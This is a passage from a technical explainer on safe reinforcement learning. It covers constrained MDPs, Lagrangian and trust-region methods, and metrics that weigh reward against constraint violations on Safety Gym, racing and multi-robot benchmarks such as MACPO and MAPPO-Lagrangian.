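# Evaluating safe reinforcement learning on multi-robot and racing benchmarks: reward against constraint violations

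## What safe reinforcement learning optimises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error. At each time step, the program observes the state of its surroundings, chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. The rule that turns states into actions is the policy, usually a neural network, which training adjusts to increase the reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which is a count of unsafe events, and limits how much cost a policy may accumulate. Researchers compare these methods mostly in simulation, and two common test beds are teams of robots that share a space and cars that race round a track.

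A simulated racing car illustrates the main terms, with invented numbers to keep the arithmetic easy. The policy reads the car's speed and position and sets its steering and throttle. An episode is one attempt of 1,000 time steps. The car earns reward for every metre of progress, and the total over the episode is the return. The simulator adds a cost of 1 for every step the car's wheels are off the track, and the sum is the episode cost. The car can either stay on the asphalt, for a return of 800 and an episode cost of 0, or cut the corners, for a return of 900 and an episode cost of 40. The task allows an average episode cost of 25, which is called the cost limit and written d. Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe such thresholds as settings that a human selects in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

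### The constrained problem, for one agent and for several

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

Here π is the policy, J_R is its expected return and J_C is its expected episode cost. Both expectations are averages over the randomness in the environment and in the policy's choice of actions. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit, and a policy is feasible if it meets every limit.

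Textbook definitions discount future rewards and costs, multiplying those t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ slightly below 1. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) instead compares the undiscounted episode cost with the limit, which is possible because its episodes have a fixed length. A car that spends all 1,000 steps off the track has an undiscounted cost of 1,000, but with γ = 0.99 its discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so a limit of 25 imposes a different constraint in each case.

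The best feasible policy for the racing car is to cut in 62.5% of episodes, picked at random, for an average cost of exactly 25 and an average return of 862.5. Cutting in every episode would break the cost limit, so the policy cuts only as often as the limit allows. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit Eitan Altman's 1999 book with the general result that a CMDP with finitely many states has an optimal policy that stays the same over time but may have to randomise.

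With several robots, the CMDP becomes a constrained Markov game. *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (Gu, Kuba and colleagues, 2021) defines a version in which all agents share one reward, but each has its own costs and limits. An agent's immediate cost depends only on the common state and its own action, but other agents can affect its later costs because their actions help determine the next state. Gu and colleagues give the example of two cars that enter an unprotected junction, each unaware of the other, where the two choices are unsafe together even though each is locally safe. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used suite of test tasks, adopts the same definition.

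Per-agent costs work only if each violation can be attributed to a particular agent. In *SafeDiSTL*, Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026) give the example of robots that carry one rigid load together. If the load hits an obstacle, the collision can't be attributed to any one robot, so their game has a single team cost with a single limit. They measure that cost by the deepest violation in the episode rather than by a running sum, so a long, shallow violation can have a lower cost than a brief, deep one. Two studies that report an "episode cost" can therefore be measuring different things.

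Both games are cooperative, but cars racing each other do not share a reward, because one car's gain in position is another's loss. A race between separate teams therefore needs a formulation in which each team maximises its own return.

### What each family of methods does in one update

Most comparisons start from an algorithm that ignores cost, usually PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) or SAC (Soft Actor-Critic). PPO collects a fresh batch of experience with the current policy and makes actions more likely if they turned out better than that policy's average in the same state. This margin is the action's advantage. PPO also clips the objective so that one batch gives little incentive for a large change to the policy. SAC stores and reuses old experience, and it rewards the policy for keeping some randomness. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports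 that constrained versions of SAC make better use of each sample, while those of PPO update more steadily but need more samples.

The simplest way to include cost is a fixed penalty. The designer picks a weight w before training and replaces the reward r with r − wc, where c is the cost of the step. In the racing example, cutting corners now scores 900 − 40w against 800 for clean driving, so the two tie at w = 2.5. Below 2.5, the best policy always cuts corners and breaks the limit. Above 2.5, it never cuts them and earns 62.5 points less return than the limit would have allowed. At 2.5, every mixture of the two ties, so the penalised score does not identify the mixture that earns the most return within the limit. Ray and colleagues object that a designer cannot work out the correct weight from a safety requirement before running the algorithm, and that a weight that eventually yields a safe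 policy does nothing about violations during training. Results can also be sensitive to the weight. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle with part of the circle out of bounds. A weight of 1 produced policies that incurred massive costs, and a weight of 5 produced policies that never learned to earn any reward.

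A Lagrangian method lets the weight move. It maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d), where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and after each batch it corrects λ by the rule

λ_new = max(0, λ_old + η(J_C − d))

with η a small step size. The multiplier rises while cost is above the limit, falls while cost is below it, and never goes negative. Kushwaha and colleagues read it as the price of a violation. Take λ = 2.4, η = 0.02 and a car that always cuts corners, so that J_C = 40. The excess is 15, the correction is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, and λ becomes 2.7. At that price the shortcut scores 900 − 108 = 792 and no longer pays.

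Stooke and colleagues lay out a full training iteration:

1. Run the current policy and record rewards and costs separately.
2. Estimate J_C from the batch and update λ.
3. Update two value estimators, one for reward and one for cost. They keep the two apart because λ can change quickly.
4. Move the policy in the direction that raises J_R − λJ_C, and divide the step by 1 + λ so that a large multiplier does not cause a huge jump.

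In code, this is a small addition to PPO or SAC. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as one substitution, replacing the unconstrained algorithm's advantage for reward with that advantage minus λ times the advantage for cost.

λ and the policy oscillate because each keeps adjusting to the other. If the racing car responds to λ = 2.7 by driving cleanly, its cost drops to 0, the next correction is 0.02 × (−25) = −0.5, and at λ = 2.2 the shortcut is again the better choice. Over many such updates the cost averages about 25, although no single policy in the sequence has a cost of 25. Real policies change less abruptly, but Stooke and colleagues show that the cycle is inherent in the update rule. In control engineering terms, the rule is a purely integral controller, which responds late and overshoots because it reacts only to accumulated error. They add a term for the size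 of the current excess and another for how fast the cost is rising, which makes the rule a PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller. *LOCU* (2026), a paper on training under several constraints at once, calls choosing the three PID gains a practical bottleneck and describes multiplier training in general as sensitive to the starting value of λ and the relative step sizes.

Trust-region methods aim to satisfy the cost limit at each update. The best known is CPO, from the 2017 paper "Constrained Policy Optimization". CPO uses a batch of experience to estimate how a small change of policy would affect reward and cost. It then selects the policy with the highest predicted reward whose predicted cost is at most d and whose distance from the old policy is at most δ. The distance is the average KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. CPO also uses a multiplier,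 but solves for a new one at every update. If no nearby policy satisfies the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that only lowers cost. Finally, it shortens the proposed step until the constraints hold according to estimates from the batch.

Achiam and colleagues prove that after such an update the cost can exceed the limit by at most √(2δ)·γε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. This bound is loose. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. If ε is 0.1, the excess can be 140, which is more than the racing car's total discounted cost would be if it were always off the track. The practical algorithm also replaces the exact problem with approximations, so CPO's safety in a given task has to be measured rather than inferred from the theorem.

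Both approaches have multi-agent versions, which Gu and colleagues introduced together. In MACPO, the agents update one after another, and each solves its own constrained trust-region problem, taking into account the new policies of the agents before it. MAPPO-Lagrangian gives each agent a PPO-style update with multipliers for its costs. Gu and colleagues prove that return never falls and every constraint holds at every iteration, but only for an idealised procedure that limits the policy change in every state. They concede that checking every state can be intractable in practice.

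A safety filter leaves the objective unchanged and sits between the policy and the motors. When the racing policy outputs full throttle into a hairpin, the filter checks whether the car would stay on the track. If not, it substitutes another action, often the closest one that passes the check. Many filters run the check with a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the state whose rate of change the filter restricts so that the car stays within a safe set. The check requires a model of how the car responds and is only as accurate as that model. A filter can also be combined with any of the other families, but when a system uses both a multiplier in training and a filter, it is harder to tell which of them kept the car on the track.

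### Three demands that all go by the name of safety

The CMDP limits the average cost per episode, so a policy can satisfy the constraint and still exceed the limit in some episodes. The racing policy that cuts corners in 62.5% of its episodes has a cost of 40 in each of them, yet its average cost is exactly the limit of 25. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists stricter alternatives as separate problems. One of them requires the cumulative cost to stay within its threshold with probability 1, and the racing policy fails this requirement.

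An even stricter requirement is that no step be unsafe. Some hazards require this because a single violation can be serious. Kushwaha and colleagues mention torque limits on robot arms, where exceeding the limit once can ruin the hardware, and the distance a self-driving car must keep from other vehicles. An average constraint approximates this requirement only when d is tiny. Wachi and colleagues relate the two formulations using the fact that the probability of at least one unsafe step in an episode cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps. A limit of 0.01 therefore guarantees that at most 1% of episodes contain an unsafe step, while a limit of 25 gives no useful bound on that percentage. Kushwaha and colleagues note that hard constraints are difficult to learn, and that designers often leave them to an external mechanism such as a filter.

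Safety can also be required throughout training, since a policy that is safe at the end may have crashed thousands of times before then. Stooke and colleagues write this stronger requirement as J_C(π_m) ≤ d for every policy π_m from the first to the last. A plain Lagrangian method does not guarantee it. The method's convergence proofs rely on a multiplier that changes more slowly than the policy, which, as they point out, implies that training may produce many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of an early set of test tasks, illustrates the goal with a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any.

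How much violations during training matter depends on where the training happens. A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so if a policy only ever learns in simulation, the relevant measure is the cost of the finished policy. If a real car keeps learning on a track, the violations it commits while learning count too. Ray and colleagues expect training to move towards real-world settings like this, and they recommend measuring cost over the whole of training as well as at the end. The two measures can rank methods differently, because a method that commits more violations while exploring may finish with a policy that commits fewer.

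### Two meanings of end-to-end training

"End-to-end" has two senses in this field, and papers on racing use both. In the first, the final reward and cost of the whole system drive all the learning. A racing car might contain a network that predicts where opponents will go, a planner and a filter, and training adjusts the learned parts together according to how the car does on the track. No part is trained on a target of its own, such as predicting an opponent's position correctly. *GUARD* (2023), another safe-learning benchmark, uses the term in a related way. It classifies CPO as an end-to-end method and puts hierarchical methods, which add a separate safety layer on top of the policy, in another group.

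In robotics, the phrase more often describes a controller that uses a single network to turn raw sensor data, such as camera images, into steering and throttle commands, with no separate stages for locating the car or planning its path.

Neither sense implies the other. A network that learned to steer from camera images by copying a human driver is end-to-end in the robotics sense, although it was trained without a reward or cost. A car with separate prediction, planning and filtering modules is not end-to-end in that sense, but its builders may have trained all the modules on lap progress and collisions alone.

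## Metrics that report reward and violations together

Every method described so far produces a policy with at least two scores, its return and its cost. Neither is enough on its own, because a car can avoid accidents by never moving and can earn a high return while ignoring the edge of the track. Researchers therefore need rules for what to measure, when to measure it, and how to rank two policies when one has the higher return and the other the lower cost. Later benchmarks build on rules from two early ones, Safety Gym and Bullet-Safety-Gym.

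### Safety Gym's three measures

In Safety Gym, a simulated robot drives to a series of goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while it keeps away from hazards. Ray and colleagues built 18 constrained tasks from three robots, three jobs and two densities of hazards. A step costs 1 if the robot does anything unsafe and 0 otherwise, however many hazards it touches at once. Episodes last 1,000 steps and the cost limit in the experiments is 25. For each training run they record:

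- the average return per episode;
- the average episode cost, which they compare with d;
- the cost rate, which is the total cost of the whole training run divided by its total number of steps.

The first two metrics, measured at the end of training, describe the finished policy. The cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training. With 1,000-step episodes and a cost limit of d = 25, a cost rate of 0.025 means that training episodes had an average cost of 25, exactly the limit.

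Ray and colleagues admit that the cost rate is a debatable choice. Total cost would grow with the length of the run, which makes runs of unequal length hard to compare. Counting only the cost above the limit would ignore unsafe events below it, which also carry risk. They also point out that a run whose episode cost swings between 0 and 50 can have the same cost rate as a run that stays at 25. A long run can also average away a bad start. If a robot is unsafe on 20% of its first million steps and on 0.5% of the next nine million, its cost rate is 0.0245, just inside the threshold, despite 200,000 unsafe steps in the first tenth of training.

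To compare algorithms across all 18 tasks, Ray and colleagues divide each metric by unconstrained PPO's value on the same task. For the final cost, they use only the excess over the limit, max(0, J_C − d), divided by PPO's excess. A violation score of 0 means that the policy met the limit, and a score of 1 means that it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did. They compute the excess for each run before averaging, so a run below the limit cannot offset one above it. For example, if the limit is 25, two runs with costs of 10 and 40 have an average cost of 25, which meets the limit, but an average excess of 7.5.

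The results were averaged over the 18 tasks, with three seeds per task. TRPO (Trust Region Policy Optimization), an older algorithm related to PPO, ignores cost.

| Algorithm | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |

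CPO earns a much higher return than both Lagrangian methods, but Ray and colleagues rank it below them because their first rule places every policy that breaks the limit below every policy that meets it. They allow some slack for noise, so violation scores of 0.018 and 0.026 count as meeting the limit.

A policy can meet the constraint limit without being able to perform the task. On the six tasks with a four-legged robot, PPO-Lagrangian had a violation score of 0.021 and a return of 0.0. Unconstrained PPO learned to walk on the same tasks, so the constrained version was safe mainly because it had not learned to go anywhere.

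### Safety only at the end of training

In *Bullet-Safety-Gym*, Gronauer (2022) counts only violations by the finished policy, not those during training. This measure suits policies that learn only in simulation. The suite's 16 tasks combine four robots with four jobs. Gronauer reports that none of the tested algorithms avoided violations throughout training.

Gronauer's protocol also differs from Safety Gym's in how it handles exploration. A policy explores by adding random noise to its actions during training. Gronauer gradually shrinks this noise towards zero and switches it off for the final test. Under this protocol, CPO's average cost was within the limit on 13 of the 16 tasks, whereas Ray and colleagues found that it failed to meet the limit on nearly all of theirs. Gronauer attributes the better result to the shrinking noise, but the tasks also differ and Gronauer tuned every algorithm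 separately on every task, so the noise may not explain the whole gap. Still, a reported cost is hard to interpret without knowing whether the policy was exploring when it was measured.

Bullet-Safety-Gym's cost limits range from 0.2 to 25, so Gronauer reports cost as a multiple of the limit. On a task where a car collects apples and avoids bombs, the Lagrangian version of TRPO scored 1.35 (a cost of 0.27 against a limit of 0.2). On a task where a ball runs down an avenue, CPO scored 1.05 (about 26 against 25). The car's overshoot is larger relative to its limit, although it is smaller in absolute terms.

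When two policies both meet the cost limit d, Gronauer compares only their returns. On one task with a four-legged robot, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each earned 32% of unconstrained TRPO's return, so they tie under this rule even though CPO's cost was 0.46 of the limit and TRPO-Lagrangian's was 0.94. Under Ray and colleagues' rule, one policy that meets the limit dominates another if it is better on return or cost rate and at least as good on the other. Cost rate measures cost during training, however, so this rule also doesn't favor a policy for having a final cost far below d.

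### Several costs, each with its own limit

A car usually has to avoid more than one thing. In *Gradient Shaping for Multi-Constraint Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the robots have separate constraints on collisions or boundary crossings, going too fast, and going too slowly. The tasks are adapted from Bullet-Safety-Gym and Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym.

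If each cost c_i has its own limit ε_i, the largest ratio, max(c_i/ε_i), is a convenient summary. The policy meets every limit when this number is at most 1. Suppose a racing task allows an average of 1 collision and 25 off-track steps per episode, and a car averages 3 collisions and 30 off-track steps. The ratios are 3 and 1.2, so the summary is 3 and collisions are the main problem. Subtracting the limits instead gives excesses of 2 and 5, which makes off-track steps look like the main problem. Some of the training methods that Yao and colleagues describe penalise whichever cost has the largest excess, so on such a task they could penalise off-track steps instead of collisions.

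The ratio of violations to their limit is undefined when the limit is 0, so a task that forbids collisions needs a separate count of them. A single total of all violations, like the one in Safety Gym's experiments, loses even more information. For example, 3 collisions add little to a total that includes 30 off-track steps. An average over a team of robots can similarly hide the fact that one robot had all the collisions.

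### Equal mean costs, unequal risks

Even with one cost and one robot, the mean leaves out how violations are spread over episodes. Three rates fill in part of the gap:

- The per-step violation rate is the share of time steps on which an unsafe event occurs. If each unsafe step costs 1, this is the mean episode cost divided by the episode length.
- The episode violation rate is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds d.
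- The catastrophe rate is the share of episodes whose cost exceeds a much higher threshold, here 4d. The factor of 4 is a convention, and a study has to state it because a different factor gives a different rate.

Suppose training on a new, harder track has produced four policies. Episodes last 1,000 steps, each off-track step has a cost of 1, and d = 25. Policy A is fast and leaves the track for 40 steps in every episode. Policy B is slower and leaves it for 24 steps in every episode. Policy C has the same return as B and stays on the track for nine episodes, but spends 240 steps off it in the tenth. Policy D stays parked and collects a small return of 20.

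| Policy | Return | Mean cost | Cost ÷ limit | Per-step violation rate | Episode violation rate | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 40 | 1.6 | 4% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 700 | 24 | 0.96 | 2.4% | 0% | 0% |
| C | 700 | 24 | 0.96 | 2.4% | 10% | 10% |
| D | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

B and C differ only in the last two columns, and both satisfy the CMDP constraint. Ray and colleagues mention a stricter constraint that limits the expected cost over the worst fraction of outcomes. This would distinguish B from C, since their average costs over the worst tenth of episodes are 24 and 240.

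C is also easy to misjudge from a short test. If each episode has an independent 10% chance of a violation, a ten-episode test will contain no violations about 35% of the time, and C's measured cost will be 0.

The episode violation and catastrophe rates are also incomplete, because they don't measure how far an episode's cost exceeds the threshold. A's episode violation rate would still be 100% if it left the track for 26 steps per episode instead of 40, and C's catastrophe rate would be the same at 101 steps as at 240. Readers need the mean as well as the rates to see both the size of the problem and how often it occurs. Reporting them together takes little extra work because they all come from the same list of episode costs, except the per-step rate when a step can cost more than 1.

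### Feasible-first ranking, penalised scores and Pareto plots

A feasible-first ranking places every policy that meets the limit above every policy that breaks it, and orders those that meet it by return. Here B and C tie for first place, D is third and A is last. The ranking is useful for choosing a policy when the limit is fixed, but it can change sharply with the limit. If d were 40 instead of 25, A would move from last place to first. The ranking also places a parked car above a fast one that exceeds the limit, which is one reason racing studies report lap completion as well.

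A penalised score is return − λ × cost. The evaluator chooses the weight λ and keeps it fixed, whereas a Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier during training. A scores 900 − 40λ, B and C score 700 − 24λ, and D scores 20 for any λ.

| Price λ | A | B and C | D | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 700 | 580 | 20 | A |
| 20 | 100 | 220 | 20 | B and C |
| 30 | −300 | −20 | 20 | D |

A and B score equally when 200 = 16λ, so A leads below λ = 12.5. B and D score equally when 680 = 24λ, so B and C share the lead from 12.5 up to about 28.3, and D, the parked car, leads above that. Such a score is useful if someone can justify how much return to subtract for each off-track step. Without a reason for the choice of λ, a study could make A, B or D the winner by choosing it after seeing the results. No value of λ would separate B from C.

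Penalising only the cost above the limit removes the parked car's advantage. The score becomes return − κ × max(0, cost − d), where κ is the weight on the excess. A now scores 900 − 15κ, while B and C stay at 700 and D stays at 20. A leads when κ is below 13.3, B and C lead at every higher weight, and D never leads. *SafeRL-Kit* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) uses a penalty of this form for training. It relies on a theorem that the penalised and constrained problems have the same solutions if κ is at least as large as the constrained problem's largest optimal multiplier. The designer therefore only has to set κ high enough and doesn't need to find an exact value.

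If the evaluator calculates the excess for each episode before averaging, the score also separates B from C, because C exceeds the limit by 215 in one episode out of ten, an average excess of 21.5, while B never exceeds it.

A Pareto plot shows return on one axis and cost on the other, without requiring a penalty weight or a cost limit. Readers can rule out a policy only if another dominates it, meaning that the other is at least as good on both measures and better on one. In the example, no policy dominates another, because A has the highest return, D has the lowest cost, and B and C lie between them at the same point. The plot shows the available trade-offs, and the reader must choose among them. A fifth policy with a return of 650 and a cost of 30 would make the plot more useful, because B and C would dominate it and readers could rule it out under any cost limit and any positive penalty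 weight.

Dominance also depends on the choice of axes. Adding catastrophe rate as a third axis makes B dominate C, because the two have equal return and mean cost but only C has catastrophes.

### Scoring only the clean episodes

All these rankings, apart from the Pareto plot, treat some cost as acceptable. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is wrong for driving, where any inadmissible behaviour can lead to a catastrophic failure, so a car should keep its cost at zero as far as possible. They criticise earlier software for using non-zero thresholds.

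Their own results show how much depends on this choice. In one test, a simulated car drives through dense traffic for up to 1,000 steps and pays a cost of 1 whenever it hits something or leaves the road. These are three of the five methods they compared:

| Method | Success rate | Mean episode cost |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery RL | 78% | 14.18 |
| Exact Penalty Optimization | 73% | 4.29 |
| Feasible Actor-Critic | 68% | 3.29 |

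Recovery RL switches to a second, cautious policy when it predicts danger. Exact Penalty Optimization uses the excess penalty, and Feasible Actor-Critic is a Lagrangian method whose multiplier varies with the state. Under Safety Gym's limit of 25, all three would pass, and Recovery RL would win on success rate. None of the five methods reached zero cost on this test, so all three would fail under a limit of 0, though Feasible Actor-Critic comes closest of the three. Training also allowed some cost, since Zhang and colleagues set the limits at 0.02 or 0.1.

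If no method reaches zero, a pass-or-fail test of zero cost cannot rank them. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, replace it with two graded measures. Safety probability is the share of episodes with a cost of exactly 0. Safe reward is the average return over all episodes after setting the return of every episode with a violation to 0. For N episodes with returns R_i and costs C_i:

safety probability = (1/N) × (number of episodes with C_i = 0)

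safe reward = (1/N) × (sum of R_i over the episodes with C_i = 0)

These measures rank C above B, the reverse of their order by catastrophe rate. B leaves the track in every episode, so its safety probability and safe reward are both 0, the same as A's. C has a safety probability of 90% and, if it earns 700 in every episode, a safe reward of 630. D has a safety probability of 100% and a safe reward of 20. B is the better choice for someone who fears a single long excursion. Someone who cannot accept even a brief one would prefer C to B, but would probably reject both.

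Wagner and colleagues introduced the measures to test a new trust-region method, also called SB-TRPO. It requires each update to achieve a fixed fraction of the largest cost reduction available nearby, 75% in the main experiments, and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. This replaces CPO's separate recovery step. They compared it with ten existing methods on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds each and a cost limit of 0 for the existing methods. The table gives some of the results for a task in which a simple robot drives to goals through a dense field of hazards. CUP, another constrained method, corrects each update to respect the cost limit.

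| Method | Mean return | Mean cost | Safety probability | Safe reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUP | 7.2 | 110 | 0.15 | 0.95 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 0.47 | 1.3 |
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 0.68 | 1.6 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | 0.86 | −1.3 |

CUP has three times SB-TRPO's mean return, but most of that return comes from episodes with violations, and its safe reward is lower. CPO has the highest safety probability of the five but does less well on the task. SB-TRPO is a sensible compromise here. Its lead in safe reward is uncertain, because its mean is only 0.3 higher than PPO-Lagrangian's and the standard deviation across seeds is 0.5 for SB-TRPO and 1.1 for PPO-Lagrangian, but the gap in safety probability is clearer.

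SB-TRPO's mean cost of 18 would pass the CMDP test at the usual limit of 25. The test would not show that about 32% of the policy's episodes contain a violation, or that those episodes must have an average cost of about 56 to produce that mean.

SB-TRPO's safety probability was between 0.98 and 1.0 on the three easier tasks and between 0.66 and 0.79 on the four harder ones. Wagner and colleagues acknowledge that no method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and they recommend additional safeguards for deployed policies. They describe SB-TRPO as consistently best on safe reward or safety probability, comparing safe reward only among methods with a safety probability of at least 50%, and safety probability only among methods with positive safe reward. Even with these restrictions, some results were close. On a hopping robot with a speed limit, CPO matched SB-TRPO's safety probability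 of 1.0 and had a slightly higher safe reward, 880 against 860, a difference well within the spread between seeds.

When returns are negative, a policy can also raise its safe reward by becoming less safe. An episode with a return of −2 lowers the average if it has no violation, but counts as 0 if it has one. This is why CPO's safe reward in the table is higher than its mean return, and why safe reward should be reported with safety probability.

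### When a cost budget makes sense

The argument for a positive limit depends on what the cost represents. Wagner and colleagues accept a positive limit for soft constraints such as wear or battery use, where a robot can use some of the resource and still succeed. Ray and colleagues argue that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower cost no longer makes the system usefully safer. If two wheels on the grass for 24 steps do no harm, a score that gives policy B zero credit rejects a good driving policy.

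Wagner and colleagues object to using a budget for serious harm because the limit should reflect what is acceptable, but in practice researchers may set it at whatever level allows an algorithm to learn. Wagner and colleagues estimate that this level is about 17 on the hardest navigation tasks and well below 1 on the tasks with speed limits or circular paths, so a limit of 25 on all of them would not represent the same standard of safety.

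They tested the effect by raising the limit from 0 to 15 for four existing methods on four tasks. On a task where a car circles inside a boundary, CPO's safety probability fell from 0.99 to 0.54. They conclude that on easier tasks like this one, the methods became much less safe without substantially better rewards. CPO's result on this task doesn't fit that conclusion, because its safe reward rose from 0.96 to 8.3, above SB-TRPO's 7.5. With a limit of 0, CPO had mostly shuttled back and forth near the centre of the circle, and the higher limit let it learn the task.

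The conclusion fits the results better for a swimming robot with a speed limit, where CPO's safety probability fell from 0.99 to 0.001. But we can't tell from safe reward whether the robot swam any faster, because almost every episode now counts as 0.

A cost limit of 0 is a problem for Lagrangian methods. Cost cannot fall below 0, so the multiplier can only increase, and an early run of violations can leave a penalty that never relaxes. Wagner and colleagues note this problem, and it puts the older methods at a disadvantage in their comparison. A fairer test would also train those methods with several small positive limits and then apply the same zero-cost measures to every finished policy, since the training limit does not have to match the evaluation standard.

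A racing task can set a budget for off-track steps, because briefly leaving the track often only adds to the lap time, and a limit of 0 for collisions. It can also separately count the episodes with at least one collision.

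## Comparisons on simulated multi-robot tasks

The metrics above mostly describe one robot. For a team, researchers must also decide what counts as an agent, which agents incur the cost of an unsafe event, and how to combine the agents' costs into one number. These choices affect what a result means, because the agents in the most common "multi-agent" benchmarks are usually groups of joints in the same robot, not separate robots.

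### Who the agents are and what they pay for

Gu and colleagues released two suites of tasks in 2021, along with the methods MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian. Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo uses the MuJoCo physics simulator and mostly has legged robots, such as the four-legged Ant and the two-legged HalfCheetah. Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite uses robot arms. Safety-Gymnasium later added speed-limit tasks for the same legged robots. The agents share one reward in all of these tasks.

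| Suite and task | Agents | What earns reward | What costs 1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, Ant | 2 or 4 groups of leg joints | Running along a corridor | Coming within 1.8 m of a wall, or toppling over |
| MuJoCo, HalfCheetah | 2 to 6 groups of leg joints | Running along a corridor | Coming within 9 m of a moving obstacle |
| Robosuite, Lift | 2, 4 or 8 groups of joints in one arm | Raising an object off the table | Bringing the gripper within 2 cm of the table |
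| Robosuite, TwoArmPegInHole | 2 or 14 groups of joints in two arms | Inserting a peg into a hole | Moving the peg into an unsafe area near the hole |
| Safety-Gymnasium, velocity | 2 or 4 groups of leg joints | Running | Exceeding a speed limit |

A label such as "4x2-Ant" means four agents with two joints each. Gu and colleagues motivate this design with modular robots and with arms in which a broken joint cuts off communication. Each agent acts on partial information, so the tasks test coordination. But the cost in the running tasks depends on the position or speed of the whole body, so every agent receives the same cost at the same moment, and no agent can run into another. Good results on these tasks show that several controllers can share a body within a cost limit, but provide little evidence about whether separate robots can avoid colliding.

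Exceptions include the two-agent version of the peg task, in which each agent controls one arm, and Safety-Gymnasium tasks in which separate robots drive to goals. Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym is a later suite for a simulator that runs many copies of a task in parallel on a graphics processor. It also has tasks in which two robot hands pass objects to each other, with limits on how far the fingers may bend.

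### How MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian update a team

If all the agents change their policies at once, each one changes without accounting for the others' changes. The agents controlling an Ant's front and back legs might both lengthen their strides, and the robot could fall even though either change alone would have helped. MACPO avoids this by updating the agents one at a time, in a random order at each iteration.

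Suppose the expected return is 10. The front-leg agent finds an action that raises it to 12, and given that action, the back-leg agent finds one that raises it to 15. The team's advantage of 5 is the sum of 2 and 3. This decomposition holds for any joint action, so the team improves if each agent in turn contributes a positive amount.

The team collects its experience before any of these updates, so the later agents have to correct for the earlier agents' changes. They multiply each recorded advantage by the ratio of the new to the old probability of the earlier agents' actions. If the front-leg agent is now 1.5 times as likely to take a recorded action, the back-leg agent gives that step 1.5 times the weight.

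Each agent must also keep its own cost within its limit. Gu and colleagues prove that the rise in an agent's expected cost is at most the change predicted from that agent's own new policy, plus a constant times the sum of all the agents' policy changes. An agent can therefore ignore its teammates' new policies when it predicts its cost, as long as all the agents change their policies only slightly. The sum grows with the number of agents, so agents in a larger team need to make smaller policy changes for the same guarantee.

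As with CPO, the steps used in practice are much too large for this guarantee to be useful. The experiments use a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the constant 39,600 times the largest cost advantage. If that advantage is 0.1, a single agent taking the largest step allowed on the MuJoCo tasks, 0.0065, adds about 26 to the bound, while the cost limits on those tasks are between 0.2 and 5.

MAPPO-Lagrangian uses the same random order but replaces the constrained step with a simpler one. Each agent subtracts its cost advantages, weighted by multipliers, from the team's advantage, then takes five clipped PPO steps on the result and adjusts the multipliers after each step. This avoids a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of network parameters. But five steps may be too few to bring the cost down early in training, as Gu and colleagues observed in their cost curves.

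### The original comparison

Gu and colleagues compared the two methods with three that ignore the safety constraints. IPPO trains each agent separately with PPO, MAPPO gives the agents a shared estimate of the team's return, and HAPPO updates the agents one after another, as MACPO does. They ran each method with five random seeds per task.

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian quickly reached costs near zero on the MuJoCo tasks and the peg task, even when they started from unsafe policies. The other three methods largely violated the limits. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned a higher return than MACPO, and on the Ant tasks it also earned more than MAPPO. Neither constrained method exceeded HAPPO's return on any task.

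This comparison shows that constrained training can work for several agents, but not how good the two methods are. The three competing methods had no constraint on cost, so almost any method that accounted for it would have looked safer. A version of MAPPO with a fixed penalty would have been a harder test. Gu and colleagues also report the results as training curves rather than in a table, which makes small differences hard to judge.

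### CA-MAMBA and the speed-limit tasks

Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, use MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian as the baselines for a newer method, CA-MAMBA. Its aim is to learn from fewer steps in the environment, which would matter if the environment were a real robot. It does this with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict what will happen next and can then generate practice episodes. One round of training works as follows:

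1. The agents complete one episode in the environment, and the program records its total cost.
2. The program trains the world model on stored episodes to predict each agent's observations and cost and the shared reward.
3. Starting from stored situations, the model generates sequences of 14 steps, and the agents update their policies on the predicted reward minus λ times the predicted cost.
4. The program raises or lowers λ according to the cost of the real episode in step 1.

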